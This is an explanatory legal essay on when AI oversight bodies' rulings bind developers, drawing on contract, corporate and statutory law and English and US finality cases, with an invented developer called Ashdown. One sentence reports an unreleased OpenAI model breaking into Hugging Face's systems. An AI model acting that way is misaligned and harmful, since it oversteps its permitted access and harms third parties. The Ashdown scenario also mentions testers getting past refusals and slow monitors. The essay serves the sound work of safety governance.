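# Binding decisions by AI oversight bodies, their finality and conflicts of interest

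## What does it mean for an oversight body's decision to bind an AI developer?

Companies that develop advanced AI models submit some of their decisions to review, often on whether a model is safe enough to release. The reviewer may be a committee of the company's own directors, an outside testing group or a public regulator. Most reviewers can only recommend, but a few can make binding decisions, which the developer has a duty to follow even if it disagrees. Contract law, construction, insurance and sport have long relied on people with this power. "Umpire" here means any person or body that the parties or a law has designated to decide a question between others.

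### Advice, opinions, determinations and orders

A developer is free to refuse advice. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company's leadership approve or reject the safeguards that its internal Safety Advisory Group recommends for new models.

In an audit opinion, an auditor tells other people whether a developer's claims hold up or whether its practices meet a standard. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published something close to an audit opinion, an external review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. A developer may lose customers or insurance cover because of a bad opinion, but the opinion does not by itself oblige the company to change anything.

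A determination is a decision by a designated body on a question referred to it, such as whether a model's safeguards meet a stated requirement. The safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board can make determinations, since the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the company confirms the committee's authority to halt a model's release.

An order backed by penalties adds a punishment for refusal. The European Commission's *Article 93* powers under the EU's AI Act extend to having a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fines under Article 101 stand behind them, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

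Whether a decision binds a developer is better judged by what happens if the developer refuses than by what the decision is called. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes a "determination" on whether safeguards suffice, but this goes to the leadership as a recommendation, and the leadership can decide without the group. Article 93 of the EU AI Act uses the verb "request", which sounds like advice, but a developer that refuses can be fined.

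### Where binding force comes from

An oversight body's decision binds an AI developer only through a contract, the company's charter, a board resolution, a statute, or a licence condition. These sources differ mainly in who can enforce the duty to comply and who can remove it.

A contract binds the people who sign it. *You do the maths* (2026), a guide by the law firm Haynes Boone, explains that two companies can agree to have a named specialist settle a defined question, and must then largely accept the answer. If one side will not cooperate, the other can go to court. In a 2023 case between two North Sea energy companies, the English High Court expected that a party who obstructed the appointment of an expert would face an application for an order compelling it to take part. Meta used a contract when it agreed to follow the rulings of its Oversight Board on Facebook and Instagram posts.

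Contracts have weaknesses as a safety device. The usual remedy for breach is money, which does little good once a dangerous model has been released, and the people the model might harm usually cannot sue because they did not sign the contract. The signatories can also change the contract whenever they agree to, so its strength depends on who they are. For example, the California Attorney General's memorandum with OpenAI provides for a contract between OpenAI's nonprofit and the for-profit company it controls, giving the safety committee a right of approval over the for-profit's safety decisions. The nonprofit and the for-profit can amend that contract themselves, provided they send any material amendment to the Attorney General. The memorandum itself, by contrast, has the Attorney General as a party. Neither party can end it alone, and disputes under it go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

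A company can also bind its managers from within. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs OpenAI and many other American companies, a board may create a committee of directors and give it almost any of the board's powers. The committee has only the powers that the board's resolution or the company's bylaws give it, so the wording of the resolution determines what it can stop. The public cannot read that wording at OpenAI, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the company's restructuring, has called on OpenAI to publish the September 2024 board consent that set out the safety committee's authority.

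Such internal rules are enforced by people with a legal stake in the company: its directors, its shareholders and, for a charity, the state attorney general. The rules are vulnerable to repeal, because a board can ordinarily undo one resolution by passing another. A rule in the company's charter is harder to repeal, since amending a charter generally also takes a shareholder vote. An outside agreement can also make a resolution harder to undo. In the memorandum, OpenAI's nonprofit represented that the committee would keep its power to halt releases, and agreed to warn the Attorney General before any material change to the committee's authority.

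Statutes bind developers without their consent. Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to seek mitigation measures where its own evaluation of a model has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk across the EU. Its AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the company, and if the company offers commitments in that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding by decision. The public authority named in a statute enforces it. A developer cannot release itself from a statutory duty, so it has to persuade the authority, win in court or get the law changed. Such laws do change, as when the EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus.

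Where the law forbids an activity without a licence, as it does for running a nuclear plant or an airline, the regulator can make following another body's findings a condition of the licence and suspend an operator that ignores them. The regulator can usually change the condition later, and the operator can usually appeal against it or give up both the licence and the business. Some proposals for AI would license outside verifiers but not developers, which would give the government more control over the verifiers than over the developers.

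### Experts, arbitrators, auditors, committees and regulators

A cybersecurity specialist could be asked to judge a model's safeguards in any of five roles, and the role matters more than the specialist's knowledge.

An expert, in the legal sense, decides a defined question under a contract. Haynes Boone list among the typical questions whether goods meet a specification or performance criteria, which is similar to asking whether safeguards meet a developer's published standard. Unless the contract provides otherwise, an expert may investigate alone, form an independent view and ignore what the parties submit. An arbitrator acts more like a private judge and decides on the evidence and arguments the parties present. In English law, a statute sets out the courts' powers to supervise arbitration, but there is no such statute for expert determination, where the courts rely on a short list of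 common-law grounds for intervening. Expert determination is therefore likely to be quicker and cheaper than arbitration, but it gives the losing side less opportunity to present its case.

An auditor normally examines and reports, and somebody else decides what to do about the report. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. They use "assessment" for either or both, and reserve "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous third-party work based on deep access to non-public information. A contract or a law can attach a consequence to an auditor's report, for instance by forbidding release without a favourable opinion. The auditor's finding then operates as a determination, even if the auditor did not intend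 it as one.

A board committee is part of the developer, so when it blocks a launch, it exercises the company's own authority over the company's managers. Its decision binds the developer in the sense that it binds the executives who wanted to go ahead. A regulator is outside the company and acts for the public. It may investigate a company without waiting for two parties to bring it a dispute, decide that the company has broken a rule, and impose the fine itself.

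### Personal and structural conflicts of interest

A personal conflict of interest comes from an individual's own ties or finances, such as shares in the developer or a job offer from a competitor. The Delaware Code can protect company directors from certain legal claims over a transaction in which one of them has an interest. One way to qualify is for the board to know the material facts and for a majority of the disinterested directors to approve the transaction in good faith and without gross negligence. Although a safety ruling is not such a transaction, an oversight body can handle conflicts similarly by having the person disclose the interest and leaving the decision to colleagues without one.

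A structural conflict of interest comes from the decider's position, including who employs or pays them, and exists however honest they are. Brundage and colleagues find one in every developer that judges its own models, because the company decides when its systems are too risky to release while competing on capability, speed and market position. They also point to internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their reviews or sign off early. Disclosing the conflict or having the decider step aside does not remove it, because the replacement holds the same position. An outside reviewer who depends on the developer's fees still has some conflict.

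OpenAI's boards may have both structural and personal conflicts of interest. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain observed that every director of the nonprofit except the chair of its safety committee also sat on the board of the for-profit company that the nonprofit is supposed to oversee. That overlap is structural. The group also noted that two newly appointed directors run companies that are OpenAI customers, which may be a personal conflict for each of them. Neither fact shows that anyone made a bad decision. Bad faith means deciding dishonestly, by collusion or without exercising an honest judgment, and a person with a conflict can avoid all of those.

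### What a safety framework leaves to judgment

The question an oversight body decides usually comes from a developer's safety framework, its published rules on which model capabilities are dangerous and what safeguards those capabilities require. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists internal and external oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy, among the features these frameworks share.

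OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model reaches "High" if, for instance, it can automate attacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if, for instance, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys it, and a Critical model also needs them during development. The company defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

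Those words don't determine whether a given set of safeguards passes. The framework gives examples of evidence, such as how often testers get past the model's refusals and how fast the company patches a known jailbreak (a trick that makes a model ignore its rules). But these are only illustrative, and the company sets the pass mark for each safeguard when it plans a deployment. The Safety Advisory Group is also supposed to weigh the risk already present from other companies' models, so the same safeguards might be sufficient one year and insufficient the next. Two competent people could disagree in good faith about the same test results, and the phrase "adequate safeguards" leaves the same room for disagreement.

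Quantitative benchmarks would narrow the disagreement, because an outsider can check a score more easily than a verbal description. According to METR, the policies of xAI and Magic rely heavily on such benchmarks, unlike those of most other developers. But someone still has to judge whether a benchmark measures the danger, and capabilities have advanced so fast that a test may be of little use a year after it is chosen.

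Sometimes the standard is missing. OpenAI's 2025 framework specified no safeguards for Critical models and promised to halt development until the company had written some. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, another model it was preparing. Eleven days later it said that it was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. A rewrite after such an incident may well tighten the rules, but it also means that the company can change them while a model is waiting for a decision, so an oversight body needs to know which version applies.

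A law can make a framework legally binding while still letting the developer write it. Under California's SB 53, OpenAI faces penalties if it fails to follow a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. *Not For Private Gain* argues that this document is weaker than the older framework and omits, among other things, the promise to stop developing a model that reaches Critical. If that reading is right, SB 53 does not cover the older framework's stricter promises.

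### An invented case: Ashdown's launch

Suppose a developer called Ashdown has a framework that forbids releasing any model with dangerous cyber capability unless its safeguards are adequate. The framework does not define "adequate" but names an umpire to decide.

Everyone agrees that Ashdown's new model can break into well-defended networks with little human help. The company has trained the model to refuse requests to do this, runs automated monitors over its use and checks the identity of customers who want fewer restrictions. Two weeks before the launch, the umpire rules the safeguards inadequate. Its testers got past the refusals, and the monitors flagged the simulated attacks too late for anyone to stop them. Ashdown's engineers reply that the testers had more time and better access than a real criminal would have, and that the monitors have improved since the test. They think the umpire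 is wrong, but nobody has accused it of dishonesty.

Ashdown's options over the next two weeks depend on who oversees it. If the overseer is an outside expert under contract, Ashdown could launch anyway and risk a lawsuit from the other parties to the contract. If it is a committee of Ashdown's own directors, the executives must hold the model back, unless the full board has kept the power to overrule the committee or can repeal the resolution that created it. If it is a regulator with statutory powers, it could fine Ashdown for launching and make it recall a model that customers are already using.

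## When is an umpire's decision final in law, and what defeats it?

Ashdown's engineers think the umpire is honest but wrong, and under an ordinary contract that complaint fails. Finality means that nobody can reopen a determination merely because they think it mistaken. Lord Denning, an English appeal judge, explained in a 1976 property valuation case that two people who agree to accept a valuer's price must accept it even if it is mistaken, as long as the valuer acted honestly, because that is what they agreed to do.

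English courts used to be more willing to set aside a valuation, and a material mistake was enough reason to do so. Saidov (2019), in *Challenging a Third-Party Expert Determination*, dates the change to the mid-1970s, when the courts began to let people sue a careless valuer for negligence. Because the losing party could then claim damages from the valuer, judges had less need to disturb the valuation itself.

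Some decisions still fail. The cases come down to four questions, which a court can take in order:

- Did the umpire decide the question that the parties referred to it?
- Did the umpire follow its instructions?
- Was there fraud, collusion or bad faith?
- Did the umpire make a mistake of a kind that the contract or a statute allows a court to correct?

These questions arose in contract disputes. They apply better to an outside expert or a named engineer than to a regulator, whose decisions are subject to whatever appeal its statute provides.

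### Did the umpire decide the right question?

An umpire has power only over the question that the parties gave it. The umpire's answer binds them even if it is wrong, unless it answers a different question. If Ashdown's contract let the umpire rule only on safeguards against cyberattacks, and the umpire blocked the launch because the model contained too much information about biological viruses, the ruling would not bind Ashdown, even if it was sensible.

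Sometimes an umpire has no power to decide until someone else has acted. In *Barclays Bank v Nylon Capital* (2011), which Saidov discusses, a contract let an expert determine how partners should share their partnership's profits. The English Court of Appeal held that the expert could not act until one of the partners had made an allocation, and none had.

It can be hard to tell whether an expert has answered the right question wrongly or answered the wrong question. In one English judge's example, an expert who overlooks the porch when certifying a building has made a mistake within the job, but one who overlooks an entire storey has in effect certified a different building. Saidov finds that courts usually describe the question in general terms, such as "value the shares", and treat details of method as instructions about how to answer it. This classification can change the outcome because,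 in English law, if part of a decision falls outside the question, the rest can still bind, whereas a material departure from instructions probably means that none of the decision binds.

### Did the umpire follow its instructions?

The leading English case is *Jones v Sherwood Services plc* (1992). A company had agreed to buy another, and the two sides' accountants disagreed about the amount of certain sales, which affected the value of the shares. They referred the figure to an independent accounting firm, whose determination was to be final. According to Estates Gazette's *Jones and others v Sherwood Computer Services plc*, the firm certified the figure that the buyer's accountants considered correct, and the sellers challenged it in court as wrong. The Court of Appeal held the sellers to the certificate because the firm had done exactly what the parties asked.

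Lord Justice Dillon gave examples of what would have defeated the certificate. An expert might value the wrong number of shares, or shares in the wrong company. An expert told to hire a specialist valuer for some machinery might value it without one. In each case the expert has not done the job, and either party can refuse the result.

A few years later, a valuer made a mistake close to the wrong-company example. Maitland Chambers' *Macro & Ors v Thompson & Ors* describes how the valuer priced shares in one company using the assets of another. Saidov explains why this mistake defeated finality when the one in *Jones v Sherwood* did not. The parties in *Jones* had left the choice of which sales to include to the accountants' professional judgement, whereas the valuer's instructions settled which company's assets to use and left no room for judgement.

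Courts apply this rule strictly, even when an umpire improves on the instructions. In *Veba Oil Supply and Trading Gmbh v Petrotrade Inc* (2001), a contract for a cargo of gasoil, a type of fuel, set a maximum density of 0.876 kilograms per litre, to be measured by laboratory method D1298. According to the shipping insurer Steamship Mutual, the inspectors used another method, D4052, and reported 0.8750, just inside the limit. The trade magazine Building adds that D4052 is ten times more accurate, and that both sides accepted that a cargo which passed it would also pass D1298. A majority of the Court of Appeal nevertheless held that the result did not bind the buyers.

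On the majority's approach, any departure from instructions is material unless it is trivial, even if the correct method would have given the same result. Otherwise, a court would have to try the facts to find out whether the departure changed the result, and the parties agreed to a final determination to avoid such a trial.

CMS Law-Now's *Shell UK Ltd and Others v Enterprise Oil plc* (1999) describes a similar problem with software. Several companies shared an oil field and periodically had to recalculate their shares, with an expert to settle disagreements. The expert mapped the seabed with a different computer package from the one the contract required. Saidov reports that the judge found the departure material because it put a company that had used the correct package at a serious disadvantage in dealing with the expert's documents. The judge considered the possible effect on the process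 as well as on the result, since the effect on the result might not be clear until much later.

These cases make safety tests difficult to draft. A framework that names the benchmark, the model version and the number of hours of testing leaves the umpire less room for arbitrary choices, but each detail is also an instruction the umpire can breach. An umpire who replaced a stale benchmark with a better one would be in the same position as the fuel inspectors, unless the contract allowed substitutions.

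### Fraud, bad faith and gross mistake

Fraud or collusion defeats a determination everywhere, but the losing side seldom has direct proof of either. An early American case dealt with this problem. In 1870 a contractor called Kihlberg agreed to carry military and other government stores by wagon from a railway in Kansas to posts across the West. The government would pay according to distance, and its chief quartermaster in New Mexico would "ascertain" and "fix" the distances. The distances he fixed were shorter than the usual route, and even shorter than a straight line on the map.

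Kihlberg still lost in the US Supreme Court. In *Kihlberg v. United States* (1878), Justice Harlan held that the quartermaster's distance figures were conclusive unless there was fraud, a failure to exercise honest judgment, or "such gross mistake as would necessarily imply bad faith". Nobody had alleged fraud, and the court found the gap between his figures and the real distances too small to suggest dishonesty. It added that without an agreed way of fixing distances, the two sides might have fought over them constantly, at ruinous cost to the contractor.

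A gross mistake matters in this test because it is evidence of bad faith. A court cannot observe the quartermaster's motives, but it can compare his figure with the true distance. If he is out by a few miles, he may have used a poor map. If he records 50 miles for a journey of 500, a poor map would not explain it, and he more likely cheated or never tried to work out the distance. The error has to be large enough to rule out an honest explanation.

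In *Martinsburg & Potomac Railroad Co. v. March* (1885), the US Supreme Court held that a mistake defeats a final estimate only if it is so gross that it implies bad faith. A builder had claimed more money for grading and stonework on a railway, under a contract that made the estimates of the railroad company's engineer final. The trial judge told the jury that the estimate stood unless the engineer was guilty of fraud, intentional misconduct "or gross mistake". The Supreme Court held that those last words could mislead the jury into thinking that a large enough error was sufficient by itself.

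The trial judge had also told the jury that it could presume fraud if the engineer's price for some of the masonry was inadequate and unjust. The Supreme Court rejected that too. If the masonry belonged to a class with a fixed price in the contract, the builder had agreed to that price, and a poor bargain was not evidence that the engineer was dishonest. Both sides had foreseen that the engineer might err and had accepted that risk, but they kept the right to his honest judgment. The engineer worked for the railroad and the quartermaster had worked for the government, but that alone did not defeat either man's decisions.

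In *United States v. Wunderlich* (1951), the US Supreme Court made the test much harder to meet. The case involved a dispute between the government and contractors building a dam, whose standard contract made the Secretary of the Interior's decisions on questions of fact final. The Court of Claims set aside one of those decisions as arbitrary, capricious and grossly erroneous. The Supreme Court reinstated it because the contractors had not alleged fraud. The majority held that only fraud could defeat such a decision, and that fraud meant conscious wrongdoing, an intention to cheat or be dishonest.

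Three justices dissented. Justice Douglas thought the rule would make "a tyrant out of every contracting officer", including the incompetent and the negligent. Justice Jackson objected that the majority had dropped half of the old test. In his view, a gross mistake implying bad faith should entitle a contractor to a remedy even if it came from excessive loyalty to a department, prejudice, or false information from subordinates. "Men are more often bribed by their loyalties and ambitions than by money," he wrote. On Jackson's reading, the gross-mistake test also covers a decision-maker who never takes a bribe or lies but judges the question unfairly. An AI safety reviewer is probably also more likely to fail in this way than by taking a bribe or lying.

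The majority had said that Congress could change the standard if it was too narrow, and Congress did so in 1954 with the Wunderlich Act. The Act, as it appears in the US Code (2009), stopped the government from relying on contract terms that limited court review to fraud. A decision would be final unless it was fraudulent, capricious or arbitrary, "so grossly erroneous as necessarily to imply bad faith", or not supported by substantial evidence. The last ground was the largest change, because a contractor could now argue that the record did not contain enough evidence for the decision, without showing anything about the official's state of mind.

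On questions of fact, the US Code's *Public Contracts* title still uses almost the same list for appeals from the boards that hear federal contract disputes. For small claims, usually those of $50,000 or less, a contractor can choose a faster procedure, and a decision under it can be set aside only for fraud. Congress thus offers more finality where speed matters more and less money is at stake. The small-claims rule would be a poor model for decisions about AI launches, because wrongly blocking a launch could cost a great deal of money and wrongly permitting one could kill people.

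Finality can also protect the winner against the institution that made the decision. In the US Supreme Court's *S&E Contractors, Inc. v. United States* (1972), the Atomic Energy Commission had upheld claims by a company that built a testing facility for it in Idaho. The General Accounting Office, another federal body, then spent 33 months reviewing the case and blocked payment. The Supreme Court held that, unless there was fraud or bad faith, the Commission's decision bound the whole government and no other agency could review it again.

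Sport has a rule close to the one in *Kihlberg*. The Court of Arbitration for Sport, which hears disputes from the Olympics and most international sports, does not interfere with "field-of-play" rulings by referees and judges unless they were arbitrary or made in bad faith, for example because of a bribe. At the 2004 Olympics, judges set the South Korean gymnast Yang Tae-young's starting score for one routine a tenth of a point too low. With that tenth, his total in the all-around final would have been the highest instead of the third highest. The gymnastics federation admitted the mistake, but the court refused to change the result. One reason for such restraint is that nobody can know how the rest of a competition would have gone after a different ruling. This reason applies less to AI safety, because testers can usually rerun a test on a model.

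### Manifest error and the London Stadium case

Many English contracts make a determination final "in the absence of manifest error". This lets the parties challenge an error so obvious, and so obviously capable of affecting the result, that it leaves no room for a difference of opinion. Without those words, an honest umpire's mistake binds both sides, as long as the umpire followed its instructions. Hanke (2026), in *Manifesting grounds for challenge*, notes that parties use the phrase to prevent disputes but often end up in court over what it means.

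The most recent leading case is about West Ham United, a London football club. In 2013 the club's owner, WH Holding, took a 99-year concession to play at the stadium built for the 2012 Olympics. The stadium's public landlord, then called E20, wanted a share of any windfall if the club's shareholders sold their shares at a high price. The agreement required WH Holding to pay E20 a premium when the proceeds of a "Qualifying Transaction", adjusted under the agreement, passed £125 million. An expert would settle disputes over the calculation.

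In November 2021 an investor, 1890 Holdings, acquired 27% of WH Holding. According to CMS's *Court of Appeal confirms test for “manifest error” in football expert determination*, the investor bought 187 existing shares for about £25.8 million and 688 new shares for £125 million. It also paid £18 million for a call option to buy another 1,022 shares for £282 million.

The parties agreed that the sale of the 187 shares triggered a payment of about £2.5 million, but disagreed over the £18 million option fee. If the option was part of the same transaction as the share sale, WH Holding owed another £3.6 million. If it was a separate transaction, it fell below the threshold and WH Holding owed nothing more. Local Government Lawyer's *Public body wins Court of Appeal dispute over expert determination* reports WH Holding's commercial argument for treating them separately. The formula in effect set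 a price per share of £38,358.35, above which E20 took a cut, and the option was priced at less than half of that.

In February 2023 the expert, Terence Mowschenson, a senior barrister, sided with E20. He treated the share sale and the option as one transaction and fixed the total at £6,132,541.65. WH Holding asked the High Court to declare that his decision was not binding on it.

The High Court found two manifest errors in January 2025. The agreement gave three ways of calculating the money received, separated by "or". The expert had accepted a calculation that used one method for the shares and another for the option and then blended the results, which the judge said had "no basis in the rules". The judge also held that the expert was wrong to combine the share sale and the option. According to Fenwick Elliott's *WH Holding Ltd v E20 Stadium LLP*, he reasoned that even if the two could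 count as one transaction, the agreement had no way to calculate a single payment on both. He thought both errors were unarguably contrary to the agreement and that correcting them would have reversed the outcome.

In February 2026 the Court of Appeal unanimously restored the expert's determination. RPC's *Manifest error in expert determinations* traces the courts' disagreement to how clear they found the payment provisions. The High Court judge had found them "admirably clear" and thought applying them was a matter of doing the mathematics, but the appeal judges found them much less clear. The definition of a Qualifying Transaction was wide enough to cover a sale of shares together with an option to buy more. The word "or" could mean that different methods applied to different parts of one transaction. The expert could also consider the purpose of the provision, which was to give E20 a share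 of what the shareholders received.

Lord Justice Phillips accepted that WH Holding's reading had force and that a court interpreting the agreement for itself might prefer it. But the expert had started from an arguable reading and followed it through, so there was no manifest error. An error is not manifest if the point is arguable, even if a court would eventually decide that the expert was wrong.

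The court also rejected E20's argument that, to decide whether a mistake was "manifest", the judge should ask only whether it was immediately obvious. According to Fenwick Elliott's *WH Holding Ltd v London Stadium LLP (Formerly E20 Stadium LLP)*, Phillips held that a judge can ask whether there was a mistake and then whether it was obvious. Hanke adds that a court may hear ordinary argument at trial before deciding. This makes the test fairer but slower. The West Ham dispute ended three years after the expert's decision, even though the contract called that decision final.

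Some challenges on this ground do succeed. Hanke contrasts the stadium case with *Nawaz-Khan v UAP* (2026), in which an expert ignored what the judge called the obvious meaning of a clause. The judge described the resulting calculation as "irrational" and "arithmetically incorrect". An AI safety umpire could make a similar error by dividing by the wrong total when calculating how often a model refused dangerous requests. A ruling on whether safeguards are adequate is much harder to challenge.

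### Errors of law and the effect of giving reasons

An umpire makes an error of fact if it misreads a measurement, and an error of law if it misreads the contract or a legal rule. In a safety dispute, the rate at which testers got past a model's refusals is a question of fact, while the meaning of "adequate safeguards" in the framework is at least partly a question of law.

American federal contract law treats questions of law and questions of fact differently. The Wunderlich Act barred the government from writing contracts that made an official's decision final on a question of law, and under the current statute a contract board's decision on a question of law is not final either. A court can therefore decide the legal question afresh, but it must accept the board's findings of fact unless one of the listed grounds applies.

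English law is less settled. In a 1990s dispute between two telephone companies, a regulator had to decide on changes to their agreement, using principles that included "fully allocated costs". Lord Slynn, in the House of Lords, reasoned that if the regulator misread that phrase, he was not doing what the parties had asked. On this approach, a decision-maker who makes an error of law has not answered the right question, so a court can set the decision aside even if it was meant to be final. English judges used the same reasoning to set aside an expert's certificate that rested on a wrong reading of the word "minerals" in a lease.

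Saidov argues that this lets courts interfere too much. Parties who choose an expert accept the risk of mistakes in return for speed and low cost, and a wrong price hurts the loser equally whether the expert misread a number or a clause. Saidov wants courts to presume that an expert's legal errors bind the parties unless the contract says otherwise.

The stadium case moves the law in that direction. WH Holding also argued that the expert had departed from his instructions. This would have been easier to prove because, as Hill Dickinson's *Court of Appeal finds no manifest error in expert determination* (2026) points out, a departure from instructions need not be manifest. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument because the parties had told the expert to decide their dispute about the agreement without making a manifest error, not to interpret the agreement correctly. The Court of Appeal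 cannot overrule the House of Lords, so Lord Slynn's reasoning may still apply where a contract ties the expert to the correct meaning of a phrase. Under other contracts, an umpire who decides what "adequate" means will in practice set the standard, because a court will not overturn an arguable reading.

Errors are much harder to find when the umpire gives no reasons. The accountants in *Jones v Sherwood* issued a certificate stating only a figure, which gave the sellers little to attack. The stadium expert, however, wrote a reasoned opinion. Hill Dickinson's *Court finds expert determination not binding due to manifest errors* (2025) reports that the High Court judge inferred that parties who ask for reasons must intend to examine them for manifest errors. He was therefore willing to read the documents that the opinion relied on. The contract also protected the expert from any liability,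 so WH Holding's only possible remedy was to challenge the decision, and the judge thought this justified a fairly thorough examination.

An umpire that wants its decision to be safe from challenge therefore has a motive to say as little as possible. That would be bad for AI safety, because engineers need to know what failed in order to fix it. Saying little is also risky for the umpire if the contract requires reasons, because missing or inadequate reasons are themselves a ground of challenge. Better drafting can reduce the problem. Hanke suggests that contracts list the kinds of error that count. The parties could also require full reasons but allow a challenge only for, say, arithmetical errors and fraud.

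### Are the grounds of challenge as narrow as courts say?

Saidov thinks English judges oversimplify the law when they say, as they often do, that the grounds for challenging an expert's decision are very limited. Besides fraud, bias, deciding matters outside the question and departing from instructions, Saidov collects cases in which a decision failed or could fail because it was unfair, ambiguous, late, in the wrong form, or without the reasons the contract required.

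Some of these cases depended on delays of a few days or less. One contract required the adjudicator in a building dispute to decide by 24 November and then send the decision "forthwith". The decision went out at noon on 25 November, and the court allowed it. Another contract called for delivery as soon as possible, and a three-day delay made the decision unenforceable. An umpire working to an AI company's launch date could easily miss a deadline by that much.

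Fairness is the most open-ended ground, because courts imply a duty to act fairly and what it requires varies with the circumstances. In a case about a road, the Court of Appeal found, with one judge dissenting, that an engineer had not acted unfairly by ruling without hearing the contractor, because a legal deadline was close and one side had asked for speed. In another case, an architect had to grant a builder a "fair and reasonable" extension of time. The court rejected his decision partly because he had formed an impression of the right extension instead of calculating it from the causes of delay. A safety umpire who ruled on a general impression of a model, without relating it to the test results, might face the same objection.

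Saidov's list is long partly because it divides one idea into several. A decision that is late, in the wrong form or missing the required reasons fails to do what the contract demanded, and a careful umpire can avoid all three faults. The duty of fairness and the treatment of legal errors leave more to the judge's discretion, and Saidov wants courts to use both sparingly. The longer list is still consistent with the stadium case. A losing party that attacks the umpire's judgement faces a very high bar, and it will often do better to look for a fault in how the umpire carried out the task.

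### Three complaints about Ashdown's umpire

Suppose Ashdown's umpire is an outside expert whose rulings are final under an English contract unless there is manifest error. Ashdown wants to overturn the ruling that its safeguards are inadequate, and its lawyers consider three complaints.

The umpire may have tested the wrong version of the model. If the contract told it to test the version Ashdown planned to release, and it tested an older one, the ruling does not bind, just as a valuation of shares in the wrong company would not. Under *Veba*, Ashdown need not prove that the newer version would have passed. But if the umpire tested the version Ashdown supplied, and Ashdown improved its monitors afterwards, the umpire followed its instructions and Ashdown's remedy is to ask for a new test. Even a successful challenge would not clear the launch, because nobody would yet have found the safeguards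 adequate.

The umpire may instead have misread a log, for example by reading that the monitors took forty minutes to flag a simulated attack when they took four. Under a plain finality clause, the mistake would bind Ashdown. The exception for manifest error helps if the umpire's reasons mention the log entry, since anyone can check it in a moment. Ashdown would also have to show that the mistake was obviously capable of affecting the ruling, but the umpire's testers had also got past the model's refusals. If the reasons show that getting past the refusals was decisive on its own, the challenge fails. The American test in *Kihlberg* would be harder still to meet, because an honest person can misread a number. Before suing, Ashdown should ask the umpire to correct the mistake. Saidov notes that English courts usually read into a contract a power to correct accidental errors within a reasonable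 time, but not to reconsider the merits.

The engineers' own complaint, that the umpire's test was too harsh, is the weakest of the three in law. Some specialists would test against an unusually capable attacker and others against a typical one, so a court would probably find the umpire's choice arguable and let it stand, even if the judge agreed with Ashdown. That would change if the framework had specified the attacker, for example by giving the testers 100 hours and no inside information. Allowing extra time or access would then depart from the framework's instructions.

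## How does the law treat a decider who belongs to one side?

In *Kihlberg* and *Martinsburg*, the US Supreme Court let people who worked for one side make final decisions. This is hard to reconcile with the old rule that nobody may judge their own case. Depending on the contract and the facts, a court may refuse to enforce such a decision, enforce it because the loser agreed to it, review it more closely than usual, treat it as only temporarily binding, or require the decider to disclose the conflict of interest.

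### The rule against judging one's own cause

In 1998 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, had no immunity from extradition. The human rights organisation Amnesty International had joined the case against him. One of the judges was the unpaid chairman of a charity closely linked to Amnesty, and he had not told the parties. According to the English law reports (ICLR 1999), the House of Lords set its own decision aside without requiring proof that the link had influenced the judge.

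A judge with an interest in a case may still decide it if the parties know about the interest and consent, or if nobody else can decide it. The second exception, called necessity, applied in *United States v. Will* (1980), where federal judges challenged laws that cancelled or reduced their pay rises. The US Supreme Court heard the case because every federal judge had a similar stake. An AI developer could seldom plead necessity, since it can usually hire an outside reviewer. If no outsider could do the job because the developer refused to share its secrets, the developer would have created the necessity itself.

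The rule against bias is strictest for judges and arbitrators. LegalGuide.ie's *Expert Determination* explains that, under Irish law, the standard for an expert depends largely on the contract. If the contract requires the expert to act like a judge, the appearance of bias alone may invalidate the decision. Otherwise, a challenger would presumably have to prove actual bias.

Suppose Ashdown's umpire is a committee of three of its own directors. Ashdown sells access to its models through a cloud company. Their contract allows Ashdown to launch a model there only if its safeguards are adequate, and makes the committee's ruling on that question "conclusive". No court has ruled on an arrangement like this, so any prediction about Ashdown is an inference from disputes over buildings, leases and insurance.

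### When the decider gives way to its employer

Under many building contracts, the builder is paid only when an architect who works for the owner certifies the work. In *Hickman v Roberts* (House of Lords, 1913), the architect held back certificates because the owner told him to. He told the builders that he could not issue one against his clients' instructions, whatever he privately thought. The builders sued for payment without a certificate and won. ICLR's *Hickman & Co v Roberts* lists collusion, improper delay and the architect's disqualification among the subjects of the case.

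The builders had unusually good evidence because the architect had told them what he was doing. In a similar case, *Nash Dredging v Kestrel Marine*, the employer's instructions and pressure tainted an engineer's final certificate, according to an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site. The article adds that such pressure is not uncommon.

If Ashdown's chief executive told the committee to clear a model in time for the launch, and the directors cleared it against their own judgment, the cloud company could probably disregard the clearance. But the company would need an email or a witness to prove that this had happened.

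### When one side appoints itself

St James Homes, a property developer, was building flats in London and hired a company called Scheldebouw to clad three of the buildings. Another firm, Mace, managed the project. Mace passed on St James's instructions, but it also decided questions on which St James and Scheldebouw had opposing interests, such as how much St James owed and how much extra time Scheldebouw could have. In August 2005 St James announced that it had parted with Mace and would do Mace's job itself. When Scheldebouw objected, St James replied that it had no obligation to be impartial, and that Mace had never had one either.

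In *Scheldebouw BV v St. James Homes (Grosvenor Dock) Ltd* (2006), the contract let St James replace Mace with "any further or other person". Mr Justice Jackson held that these words did not let St James appoint itself, because such an unusual arrangement needed an express term. When Scheldebouw priced the job, it could count on a separate professional firm to make the decisions and on that firm's legal duty to make them fairly, but having St James make the decisions left it with only the duty.

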